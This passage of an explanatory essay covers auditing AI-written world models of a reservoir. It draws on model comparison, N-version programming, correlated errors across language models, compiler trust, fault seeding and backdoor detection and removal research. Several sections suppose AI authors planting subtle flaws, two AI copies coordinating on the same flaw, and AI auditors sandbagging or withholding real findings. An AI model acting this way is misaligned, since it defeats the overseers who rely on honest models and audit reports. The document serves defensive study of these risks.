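| Wet | Offline | 8.0 m | 9.94 m | 11.02 m |

The last row exposes flaw B. The search found it without a real storm and without anyone suspecting the gauge beforehand. With more variables, trying every combination soon becomes impossible, so the auditor would use an optimiser to look for the input on which the two predictions differ most.

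The search does not find flaw A. The new model's author read the same maker's manual, so the gate opens at once in that model too. Both models predict the same safe peak in the dry season, but the real dam would overflow.

### Evidence instead of a vote

To find out which model is right, the auditor has to trace the two peaks in the last row back to the assumptions behind them, here a maximum inflow of 300 cubic metres a second in one model and 400 in the other, and then look for evidence. The river records contain wet-season storms above 300, so the new model is right about the inflow.

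A vote would be quicker but much less reliable. If a third author also happened to write 300 as the fallback value, the vote would be two to one for flooding the valley.

Some safety systems treat a disagreement as an alarm. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. The reservoir's controller can take a similar precaution while the auditor investigates, by assuming that anything either model allows could happen. If either model is an over-approximation of the real reservoir, so is the combination. The controller would then hold the water at 6.9 m in the wet season whether or not the gauge was working.

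### Bisimulation

Two models can agree on every storm the auditor tries and differ on the next one. Bisimulation is a stricter test, which asks whether the models behave alike step by step, whatever happens. Let *M*₁(*s*, *a*) be the set of next states that one model allows after action *a* in state *s*, and *M*₂(*t*, *a*) the same for the other model. A bisimulation is a way of pairing states of the two models so that, for every pair (*s*, *t*) and every action *a*:

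- *s* and *t* look the same in the vocabulary the models share, for example by having the same water level.
- For every *s*′ in *M*₁(*s*, *a*), there is a *t*′ in *M*₂(*t*, *a*) that is paired with it.
- For every *t*′ in *M*₂(*t*, *a*), there is an *s*′ in *M*₁(*s*, *a*) that is paired with it.

The models are bisimilar if some such pairing includes their starting states. Bisimilarity can also be described as a game in which a challenger makes a move in either model and a defender has to copy it in the other. The models are bisimilar if the defender can always do so.

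For models with finitely many states, a program can check whether two models behave the same. It first pairs all states that look the same. Then it crosses out every pair in which one state has a move that the other can't copy, and repeats this until nothing changes. This check, called bisimulation, covers sequences of any length. Djaffal and colleagues' comparison stopped after three moves, and they name bisimulation as a next step.

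Models with probabilities need a slightly different rule, in which paired states must give the same total probability to each group of equivalent next states. A model with a 10% chance of a storm can therefore be bisimilar to one with a 6% chance of a storm from the west and a 4% chance of one from the east, if the direction affects nothing else.

This test is too strict for most audits. If one author includes evaporation and the other doesn't, the water levels differ by a millimetre, so the models are not bisimilar. The auditor can instead compare only whether the water is above 10 m, which is all the safety specification covers, and use a solver to search for a storm that causes a flood in one model but not in the other. Evaporation then matters only when the water level is very close to 10 m, but the comparison still reveals flaw B. The auditor has to repeat the comparison if the specification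 changes, because a difference that was irrelevant to flooding may matter for irrigation.

The comparison can also require copying in only one direction. If a cautious model can copy every move of a more detailed one, then anything that never happens in the cautious model also never happens in the detailed one. This is the over-approximation condition with the detailed model in place of the world.

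### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Engineers have compared independently written programs since the 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Early reliability estimates assumed that the versions would fail independently, so two programs that each fail on one in 1,000 inputs would both fail on only one in a million.

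Knight and Leveson tested this assumption. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program.

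Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and every shared fault that the preliminary analysis found involved programs from both universities.

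For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed this mistake to a weak grasp of geometry, not to the specification. In a questionnaire, the programmers also gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected strongly. They argued that the experiment used a small problem, a casual programming process and too few acceptance tests, and that a more rigorous method would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own experiments had given different results.

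Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that the UCLA group had never tested whether its programs failed independently. The specification in the UCLA group's latest experiment ran to 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led team that included one of the critics ran the same analysis on 20 programs written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

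In the critics' own figures from the UCLA experiment, the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted included one identical pair, and the five faults found by later tests included another. These numbers are small, but they fit the 1986 paper's suggestion that ordinary testing removes individual slips and leaves shared misconceptions. If an auditor compares models after checking, reading and testing them, most of the remaining flaws may be ones that several authors share.

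Redundancy still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Single programs failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and majority votes of three failed on about 0.004%. With independent failures, the votes would have failed on roughly 0.0001%.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The researchers gave the original specification to five coding tools running 23 language models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million inputs, at least two failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 predicted.

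Most failures came from one mistake in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is enormous if the points are almost in a line, even though a small circle would contain them. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several of the tools. Of 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. An ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles caused some further mismatches.

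Voting in groups of three also helped here, cutting the average from 387 failures per million to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. Voting protected against the rare program that failed very often, but it could not correct the circle mistake when two members of a group shared it. Ron and colleagues tested only one problem, and its specification has been public for decades, so it may have been in the AI systems' training data.

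### Why independent authors fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that programs can fail on the same input even if their programmers don't influence each other. Many different people might have written a given program. The difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the share of these people whose version fails on *x*.

If two authors are chosen at random, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)², so the chance that both fail on a random input is the mean of θ². If their failures were independent, it would be the square of the mean of θ. The difference is the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult (apart from a set of inputs with probability zero).

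Suppose 1% of inputs defeat a version half the time, and the other 99% defeat it 0.1% of the time:

- One version fails on 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.599% of inputs.
- If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.00599² = 0.0036% of inputs.
- In fact, both fail on 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.001² = 0.25% of inputs.

That is about 70 times the independent estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the difficult 1%.

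An auditor can also use the model to estimate how much adding another author would help. On an input that half of all authors get wrong, two models give one right and one wrong answer half the time, and five models give a mix of right and wrong answers 94% of the time. On an input that 99% of authors get wrong in the same way, even five models give a mix only 5% of the time. The slow gate may well be such an input, since everyone who relies on the manual will make the same mistake.

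It also explains why a majority vote can do worse than a single model. On an input that 60% of authors get wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse components usually make a system more reliable, but see no feasible way to validate that the components fail independently. Suppose an auditor has two models that are each wrong on one input in 10,000. If the models fail independently, both will be wrong on one in 100 million. By the rule of three, the auditor would need 300 million tests without a joint failure to support that figure, as many as it would take to show that a single model was that reliable.

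### Language models and their shared errors

Commissioning models from different companies' AI systems may not provide much variety, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two language models had both answered wrongly. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

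Models from the same company had more errors in common. But more accurate models also had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. An auditor who compares world models from two suppliers may therefore miss mistakes that both contain.

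Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a measure that corrects for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how much two independent models of the same accuracy would agree, so κ is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. κ rose with the models' ability, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. Their preliminary analysis suggests that changing the type of neural network may not be enough to prevent this rise.

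They also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. A Qwen model acting as judge rated a smaller Qwen model's answers 71% correct and a Llama model's 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). This bias is a good reason not to let an AI system settle disagreements between world models by its own judgement.

Random guessing is a slightly unfair baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allows for this by estimating from other models how tempting each question's wrong answers were. Its 38 models still shared more errors than expected by chance.

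They also looked for a way to pick pairs of models that make different errors. Their measure compresses two models' answers to the same open-ended questions, separately and together. If compressing them together saves a lot of space, the models write in similar patterns and the pair counts as less diverse. Shared errors in excess of chance fell from 0.167 for the least diverse pairs to 0.086 for the most diverse, on a scale like Goel and colleagues' κ. Ranking pairs by the meaning of their answers instead did not help, since the excess was 0.141 at one end of the ranking and 0.139 at the other. The compression measure is only a weak guide to any particular pair, and even the most diverse pairs shared more errors than chance would explain.

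Using a variety of models sometimes doesn't help at all. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 language models all failed on the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On one question they all chose the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the mistake.

These are mostly multiple-choice tests, which offer few ways to be wrong, while a world model can be wrong in thousands of ways. Two faulty world models might therefore disagree more often than two wrong answers do. The circle mistake is a reason not to rely on this, because code that looks quite different can still fail on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) therefore proposes separate measures for how differently programs are written and whether they fail together.

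### Choosing authors who differ

A common-mode error is one that appears in models that were supposed to be independent. It usually comes from something the authors share:

| What the authors share | A mistake both may make | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A source document | The gate opens at once | Measurements, or someone who operates the gate |
| A brief or prompt | Driftwood is missing because the brief doesn't mention it | Briefs that different people write separately |
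| Training data | A textbook formula appears where it doesn't apply | A method that doesn't use the formula |

Rewording the same material is not enough to make models independent. Knight and Leveson mention an experiment that used specifications in three different languages, but one person wrote all three, so only the syntax was independent. In another project, the team compared two independently written formal specifications before anyone wrote a program, which let them repair mistakes in the specifications. The reservoir's auditor could likewise ask two people to describe how the dam works and compare their accounts before any AI system sees them.

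Different methods can fail together even less often than independence predicts. In the Eckhardt-Lee example, suppose one method has trouble with 1% of inputs and another has trouble with a different 1%. They then fail together on about 0.001% of inputs, whereas independence predicts 0.0036%.

For the reservoir, the auditor could train a small network on the gauge readings. For the storm of 200 cubic metres a second that starts at 7.0 m, the network should predict about 7.7 m after an hour, as happened in similar storms. Both written models give 7.29 m, so flaw A now shows up as a disagreement. The network may be much worse than the written models in other respects, but it is still useful for the comparison as long as it makes different mistakes.

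Human authors also make the same mistakes as each other, as the 27 programs showed, but a person who works at the dam knows things that aren't in any document. A human team is expensive, so it makes sense to have it model only the least documented parts, such as the gate and the gauge.

### Disagreements that are not errors

Two models can differ because the situation allows more than one reasonable description. Djaffal and colleagues suspect this happened in the games where five language models all diverged from the reference. In their open-ended situations, 10 of Claude Opus 5's 11 valid models included chance events, compared with 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 11. One model may treat a neighbour's reaction as random and another as fixed, and neither choice is obviously wrong.

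Even a single AI system can produce different models from the same description. Djaffal and colleagues gave each language model the same game description three times, and the three results had the same structure in only 15 of 45 cases. Asking the same system again is therefore an easy way to find the parts of a description that need clarifying, though it won't reveal mistakes the system makes every time.

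The auditor should first ask whether a disagreement can change the answer to the safety question. If it can't, the auditor need only record it. If it can, and no evidence favours either version, the model should allow both.

### When the authors could coordinate

Comparison works well against a single author who plants a flaw, because an honest second author has no reason to introduce the same one. It works badly if both authors want the flaw. Two copies of one AI system might plant the same flaw without communicating. If each looked for the least conspicuous place to weaken its model, both might choose the value the model uses when a gauge breaks, and the comparison would show no difference.

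The auditor can make it harder for the AI systems to coordinate by using systems from different developers, keeping their files separate and not telling them which parts will be compared. These steps don't remove a motive the systems share, so for any part where a planted flaw would be disastrous, at least one of the models being compared should come from people or from measurements.

### Diverse double-compiling

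Comparison can also protect the tools that turn a model into a running program. A compiler translates source code into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. A corrupted compiler could recognise the reservoir model and change 400 to 300 during translation. The dam's computer would then run a flawed model even though the source code was correct.

Reading a compiler's source code may not reveal that the compiler is malicious. In a well-known 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a backdoor to other programs and reinserts the malicious instructions whenever it compiles itself, even though they don't appear in any source code. When Schneier wrote *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), the accepted view was still that there was no defence.

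Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed one. Call the suspect executable *A* and its published source code *s*. The auditor needs a second compiler, *T*, and takes three steps:

1. Compile *s* with *T*. The result, *A*₁, should behave as *s* prescribes, although its machine instructions will differ from those of *A*.
2. Compile *s* again, this time with *A*₁. Call the result *A*₂.
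3. Compare *A*₂ with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* is what its source code produces when the compiler compiles itself, *A* and *A*₂ must be identical, because two compilers that both follow *s* have translated the same text. If *A* contains hidden instructions that aren't in *s*, then *A*₂ lacks them and the files differ. Wheeler points out that a corrupted compiler can pass an ordinary self-test, in which a compiler recompiles itself and checks that the result stays the same.

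The method works only if *T* can compile *s* correctly and the same source and settings always produce the same file. Even a stray timestamp can cause a harmless mismatch. If a different compiler originally produced *A*, the first step must compile that compiler's source code instead of *s*, and the second step uses the result to compile *s*.

Above all, *T* must not contain the same tampering. In a mailing-list discussion, *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson* (2023), Jeremiah Orians said that the auditor needs either a trusted compiler or two compilers that share no compromise. Wheeler replied that the dissertation explains how to obtain such compilers. An auditor who worries about AI authors could choose a compiler released before AI systems wrote code.

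A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source code. If flaw B is in the reservoir model's source, an uncompromised compiler will reproduce it in the executable.

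## Searching for planted flaws

If the author may have planted a flaw in the source code, the auditor has to search differently than for accidental mistakes, and finding nothing is weaker evidence that the code is sound.

### What changes when the author may be an opponent

Random tests are much less effective against planted flaws, because their success depends on how often a flaw appears, and whoever plants the flaw can make it rare. Thirty thousand random tests would probably catch a flaw that affects one situation in 10,000, but they have only a 0.003% chance of catching one that affects one in a billion.

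The auditor therefore looks where a flaw would be useful to somebody. A good place to start is the model's exceptions, meaning the lines that make it behave differently in particular circumstances. For each one, the auditor asks which way it moves the prediction, who could bring those circumstances about and who would gain. Suppose the reservoir model had three exceptions:

| Exception | Effect on the predicted water level | Who might want it | Verdict |
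|---|---|---|---|
| The largest inflow is 300 m³/s when the gauge is offline | Too low in the wet season | Farmers who want more storage, or anyone who wants a flood | A finding that blocks approval |
| The gate releases nothing during a power cut | Higher | Nobody obvious | Acceptable once an engineer confirms that the gate needs power |
| Evaporation stops in November | Slightly higher | Nobody obvious | A finding, because nobody can explain it |

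The evaporation rule errs on the safe side, but it still counts as a finding, because a pointless special case might be half of a flaw whose other half the auditor has not found. The auditor would need some sign of an error before objecting to an honest author's line, but an author who might be an opponent has to show why the line is there. The author has to point to something the auditor can check, such as a wiring diagram, because an AI system can write a fluent explanation for any line.

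These questions would not expose flaw A, because it is an omission rather than an exception. The auditor should therefore also ask them about omissions, starting from a list of what the real dam contains.

### Exercises with voting software

In the early 2000s, American election officials were buying voting machines that kept no paper record, and security researchers wanted to know whether an insider could rig one without anybody noticing. A graduate course at Rice University explored this question with an exercise called Hack-a-Vote, which used a simplified voting program of about 2,000 lines. Pairs of students played corrupt developers and spent two weeks rigging the program, trying not to get caught. Each pair then had a week to find the flaws in two programs that other pairs had rigged.

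Two pairs of auditors examined each program. At least one pair found each flaw except one, and both pairs found about two-thirds of the flaws. If the pairs were equally good and worked independently, each would find about 82% of the flaws (0.82² ≈ 0.67), and both would miss about 3%. The flaw that both pairs missed could disable the voting machines. Sometimes the auditors noticed the altered code but misjudged what it did, as with one change meant to remove a candidate from the final count.

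The conditions mostly favoured the auditors. They had worked on the original program, its code was clean and well commented, and the rules forbade drastic changes. They also knew that every program they received was rigged. But they had other courses to attend, and they were not allowed to compare the rigged program with the original, which would have shown them every changed line in seconds.

An auditor of a world model should insist on this kind of access wherever it exists. If an AI system has revised a model that already passed an audit, the old version serves as the clean original, and the auditor can start with the differences. Records of who changed what also help. In 2003, Linux developers discovered an attempt to insert malicious code into Linux because the change had not come through the proper channels.

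A later exercise dealt with authors who might lie to the reviewers. Ka-Ping Yee had designed a voting program, Pvote, to be as secure and easy to verify as possible. Yee and David Wagner then deliberately added a bug and asked reviewers to find it. According to Wagner's account in Financial Cryptography's *The Ka-Ping challenge* (2013), they chose a bug that would survive the usual pre-election test, in which officials cast at least one vote for each candidate and check the totals. The reviewers knew that a particular 100 lines contained at least one bug, which is much more than an auditor normally knows.

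Yee and Wagner told the reviewers to treat them as untrusted adversaries. To save time, they promised truthful answers to factual questions that the reviewers could in principle have settled mechanically or from an independent source, such as how a Python command works. They might lie about anything else. The same rule suits an AI author. The auditor can ask it where the model uses a variable, because a text search can check the answer, but should not rely on its account of why the variable is there.

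Researchers have since applied the format to AI systems. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is about models that hide part of their ability. This is a particular worry if AI systems do the auditing, because an AI auditor could see a flaw and pretend to have missed it.

### Seeding flaws to measure the search

The auditor can run a similar exercise on the model that needs approval. One team adds flaws to a copy of the model. A second team receives the copy, the usual documents and a fixed amount of time, but does not know how many flaws were added or where. A third party keeps the list of added flaws. Including some copies with no added flaws helps measure how often the second team raises false alarms.

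The searchers should support each finding with a concrete case that gives the starting state, the actions, the model's prediction and the correct prediction. Otherwise they could score well by flagging half the model as suspicious. Afterwards, someone has to check that the version going into use is the original and not one of the copies with planted flaws.

This method, fault seeding, also gives an estimate of how many real flaws remain. It works like the estimate of fish in a lake, except that the team adds its own marked fish. Suppose the team seeds 20 flaws, and the searchers find 15 of them along with 6 others that nobody had seeded. They found 75% of the seeded flaws. If they also found 75% of the real ones, then

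real flaws ≈ 6 × 20 / 15 = 8

so about 2 remain. With only 20 seeded flaws, the 75% is itself uncertain. The searchers' true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 91%, which puts the total between 7 and 12.

The larger problem is that real flaws may be harder to find than seeded ones. The estimate changes a great deal if they are:

| Share of real flaws that the searchers find | Real flaws in all | Real flaws that remain |
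|---|---|---|
| 75% | 8 | 2 |
| 50% | 12 | 6 |
| 25% | 24 | 18 |

The exercise can't show which row is correct. A team that invents 20 flaws in an afternoon will probably produce obvious ones, whereas an AI author may have considered thousands of places to plant a flaw and chosen the best. Seeding mistakes that earlier audits missed would be a fairer test, although no opponent planted those mistakes either.

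An AI searcher that can tell the seeded flaws from the real ones could report all the seeded flaws and withhold the rest. Its high score would make the audit look better than it was.

Fault seeding is therefore more useful for rejecting an audit than for approving a model. Searchers who miss half of the seeded flaws would presumably do no better against a clever opponent, so their report of no other flaws is weak evidence that the model has none. Even finding all 20 seeded flaws shows, with 95% confidence, only that searchers find at least 86% of similar flaws (0.86²⁰ is about 0.05).

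### Attacking a specification from two sides

Searchers also need definite targets. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, provide some for AI systems that review formal specifications. They took 500 real software problems whose correct repairs people already knew, and had AI systems write a formal specification for each repair. Other AI systems then attacked the specification from opposite sides:

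- One attack looks for a wrong program that passes. The attacker writes a faulty program and runs the verifier on it. If the verifier accepts it, the specification is too weak.
- The other attack looks for departures from the intended behaviour. The attacker searches for an input on which the specification disagrees with the correctly repaired code. If there is one, a correct program might fail.

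Attackers also write sets of programs, each labeled with the verdict it should receive. The verifier checks whether the specification gives that verdict, and anyone can rerun these tests.

The specifications also rely on simplified descriptions of existing functions, much as the reservoir model relies on a simplified gate. Attackers run the real function on random and hand-picked inputs, and one input that contradicts the description is enough to reject it.

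At the reservoir, one role would be to try to write a controller that passes the safety proof but floods the valley. A controller that holds the water level at 8.0 m in the wet season whenever the gauge is offline could do this. The other role would be to look for anything the real river does that the model rules out, and this search would find wet-season storms above 300 cubic metres a second.

Deliberate attacks found many errors that ordinary tests had missed. The AI system Claude Opus 4.8 wrote repairs for the 500 problems, and 85.0% of them passed all the tests. AI attackers then looked for inputs on which these repairs behaved differently from the correct ones, and only 58.2% of the 500 survived. The attackers had thus overturned nearly a third of the repairs that had passed. (The figure of about a quarter that Ma and colleagues give is a share of all 500.)

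They also asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write specifications from the problem descriptions and the existing code alone. Only 56% satisfied at least two of three AI auditors, averaged over three verification systems. The most common failure, in 42.5% of cases, was specifying only part of the required behaviour. In 13.1%, the specification ruled out correct behaviour, and each of the other three kinds of failure occurred in fewer than 4%. Nobody had asked Claude to plant flaws, so a planted omission would look just like its most common honest mistake.

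The method is harder to apply to world models because Ma and colleagues could compare each specification with a correct repair, whereas the reservoir model's auditor can compare it only with the reservoir itself. They describe the AI auditors' verdicts as evidence rather than proof, and accept that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal intention. A majority vote is also the wrong rule if the model's author may be hostile. One auditor with a concrete counterexample should be able to block a model, even if two others found nothing.

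### When detection is possible

Ordinary tests miss some hidden triggers in learned world models. Finding some of these triggers is provably at least as hard as breaking standard encryption.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a more hopeful answer to a narrower question, whether a defender can tell that a particular input triggers a planted flaw. The reservoir's controller could run this check every time it uses its model. An alarm would come in time, because the water is still at 6.9 m when the gauge goes offline in the wet season, and the controller can keep it at that level.

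They define the problem as a game about functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an honest function and the mix of inputs it will meet.
2. Chance picks one input from that mix as the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces the honest function with one that gives the wrong answer on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
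4. The defender receives either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

Both functions must belong to a class that the defender knows, and how well the defender can do depends on how flexible that class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For rules of the form "the dam floods if the inflow exceeds some limit", *d* is 1. Such a rule can give either answer for a single inflow, but no limit makes the dam flood at 200 cubic metres a second and stay safe at 300.

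Suppose the defender has unlimited computing time and ε is one in 10,000. The defender draws about 2,000 random inputs and records the suspect function's answers. The chance that any of these answers was altered is at most 20%. The defender then learns a new function in the same class from this sample and uses it to predict the answer for the input in question. After repeating this with many fresh samples, the defender takes a majority vote of the predictions and raises the alarm if it contradicts the suspect function's answer.

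Christiano and colleagues prove that, with enough repetitions, the defender is right with probability of at least about

1 − 15*d*ε

For *d* = 20 and ε = 1/10,000, that is 97%. The method works because a simple class has little room for exceptions. A function with a rare exception is therefore unusual in the class, and functions learned from small samples tend not to have the exception. If *d* is 10,000, the class has room for an exception almost anywhere, and the formula guarantees nothing. The paper also proves that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

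The general method takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the functions in a class from examples, the class also has a fast defence. But the class of all logical circuits of moderate size, which covers most practical programs, provably has no fast defence under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, allow a much quicker defence. The defender counts the questions an input passes through and raises an alarm if there are too many. An answer that takes 20 questions to reach applies to about one random input in a million, so in a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, at most 0.1% of random inputs go that deep, and false alarms are rare. An alteration that affects very few inputs has to involve a long chain of questions somewhere, and because the trigger is random, that chain is almost certainly in the altered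 tree rather than the unaltered one.

A written world model often resembles a decision tree, so the auditor could list its longest chains of conditions and ask what each is for. This would not reveal flaw B, which has only two conditions. Flaw B is rare only because gauges seldom fail, while the tree result assumes that all inputs are equally likely.

The most important assumption is that the trigger is random. If the attacker chose it, they could start from an honest function suited to that trigger, and the defender might be unable to tell whether the function had been tampered with. A real attacker chooses the trigger, or at least prefers one that is easy to bring about, such as cutting a cable. Christiano and colleagues study these flaws as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only when they seem to be in training, and they acknowledge that the assumption doesn't fit that case either.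 They also doubt defences that rely on learning, because a similar learning process may have produced the bad behaviour.

They put more hope in defences that examine how a function reaches its answer, as the tree defence does. But examining each part separately is not enough, and they give a formula that makes an exception for a single input even though every part receives ordinary-looking inputs. Rewriting the formula in a simpler, equivalent form makes the exception visible. An auditor could likewise have a program simplify a world model's conditions before anyone reads them.

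Access to the model's history could also help. In the proof about circuits, the defender fails because they cannot work out, from the altered program, the key that the attacker used to build it. With the key, they could easily find the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that records of a model's training might help a defender in the same way, which is another reason for an auditor to ask for an AI author's drafts and logs.

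### Removing a flaw without finding it

A flaw that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this with washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

The idea comes from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock, but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u* and uses the program to compute *x* + *u*, then *y* − *u*, then the sum of the two results. The *u* cancels out, so the answer should be *x* + *y*. All three calculations involve random numbers, so it doesn't matter whether the program is wrong about *x* + *y* itself. The chance that at least one of the three results is wrong is about 39%, which is higher than the original 15%,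 but repeating the procedure with 201 different values of *u* and taking the most common answer brings the chance of error below one in 1,000.

The same approach works for a learned model when the quantity it predicts follows a straight line. In a three-hour storm with the gate open throughout, the water rises by 0.0108 m for each cubic metre a second of inflow beyond the 120 that the gate releases. Suppose a learned model gets this right nearly everywhere, but someone has made it predict a harmless rise for an inflow of 400. The auditor can find the correct rise without noticing the flaw, by using the model's predictions for other inflows. The model predicts a rise of 0.86 m for an inflow of 200 and 1.94 m for 300, and extending the line gives the correct rise of 3.02 m for 400.

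With many variables, the method picks two random points that lie on a line with the input in question. Each point, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input, so a rare flaw is unlikely to affect either. The method repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the results. Testing nearby inputs instead would be less reliable, because a flaw can affect all of them.

Extending a line also magnifies small errors. If the prediction for 200 is 1 cm too low and the one for 300 is 1 cm too high, the result for 400 is 3 cm too high. In general, the error can grow in proportion to the number of variables. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this growth when the noise in the real data is random and not malicious. They have a similar method for polynomial curves, where errors can grow much faster.

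For some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees, an auditor can replace the entire model. The procedure uses the suspect model only to identify which combinations of variables matter, then measures the strength of each from trusted data. The finished model is essentially the same whichever accurate model the supplier delivered, so the supplier cannot influence how it handles rare cases.

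The proofs require two conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with random samples from the world. The world must also be close to a known simple form, such as a straight line. The defender usually has to assume this second condition, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

The detection and removal results therefore apply against different opponents:

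| | Detection (Christiano and colleagues) | Removal (Goldwasser and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| The opponent chooses | The honest function, the mix of inputs and the altered function | The altered model and the input to attack |
| The opponent does not choose | The trigger | How the world behaves |
| The defender needs | The function's full description | Answers to queries, and sometimes trusted data |
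| The defender gets | A verdict on one input | A replacement answer or a replacement model |

The removal assumptions are closer to the reservoir's situation, since an AI author can't change how the river behaves but may well be able to cut a cable. However, removal guarantees only that the replacement is accurate on average and that the opponent has no influence over particular cases. The replacement could still be wrong about the largest storms by accident, so a safety proof would need a separate limit on that error.

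It also does nothing about flaw A. That flaw affects every storm, so the straight line through the model's predictions is wrong too. An accuracy check against real storms would reveal the flaw before the removal began.

Few real systems follow a simple form everywhere. At the reservoir, the straight line holds only until the water reaches the crest and starts to spill over. A method that assumes a line beyond that point would mistake the real effect of the spillover for a planted flaw and remove it. The results also concern only single predictions, and a planner that chains hundreds of them would have to allow for the errors adding up.

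### Rules that leave less room

All this is easier if the auditor can set rules before the AI author starts work. Each of the four below prevents some flaws and has a cost:

| Rule | Flaws it makes harder to plant | What can still get through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a simple modelling language | Exceptions in tangled code | Plain statements that are false | Some systems don't fit the language |
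| Justify every exception | Special cases without a source | Omissions | Experts' time |
| Rebuild from trusted data | Flaws in the old model, found or not | Flaws in the data or the new builder | Computing, and collecting the data |
| Refuse models too large to audit | Anything that relies on tired reviewers | Flaws in a short model | Less detail |

The theory supports using simple languages, since a defender can check a decision tree by following one path but has no fast defence for circuits in general. Christiano and colleagues also describe functions that no fast algorithm can learn, each with a single exception written in a separate, labelled place. A defender can easily detect the exception by checking whether the input matches the one written there. This suggests that a modelling language could require all exceptions to be in one list and reject any that appear elsewhere. The language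 itself would have to enforce this rule, because an opponent won't follow a convention.

Ma and colleagues set a strict standard for justification. When their auditors compare a formal program with the real repair, they accept only two kinds of difference, a change to a data type that the verifier can handle and an approved description in place of an existing function. They send the work back for any other difference, even if nobody can show that it does harm. For the reservoir, the auditor might accept an exception only if it is supported by a measurement, a law of physics or the signature of an engineer who takes responsibility for it.

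Rebuilding from trusted data is the most thorough remedy for a learned model, because it removes even the flaws that nobody has found. It also takes the most resources, and Goldwasser and colleagues designed their methods to use fewer. Liu and colleagues warn that one compromised world model can generate flawed training data for many others, and that a system may store the results of an attack as ordinary experience. The auditor should therefore rebuild from the original gauge readings and leave out anything the old model generated, including simulated storms.

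The size limit is the simplest rule to apply, and experience with voting software suggests that it matters. The Hack-a-Vote students each had to cover about 400 lines per working day of a program they already knew, and each pair still seems to have missed nearly a fifth of the flaws. Matt Blaze led a review of a commercial voting system with more than 800,000 lines. The team of eight, which included Yee, had less than two months, so each person had to cover well over 2,000 lines per working day. Another voting system, with more than 50,000 lines, was reviewed by a company whose employee estimated a 99.9% chance that malicious code in it would go unnoticed.

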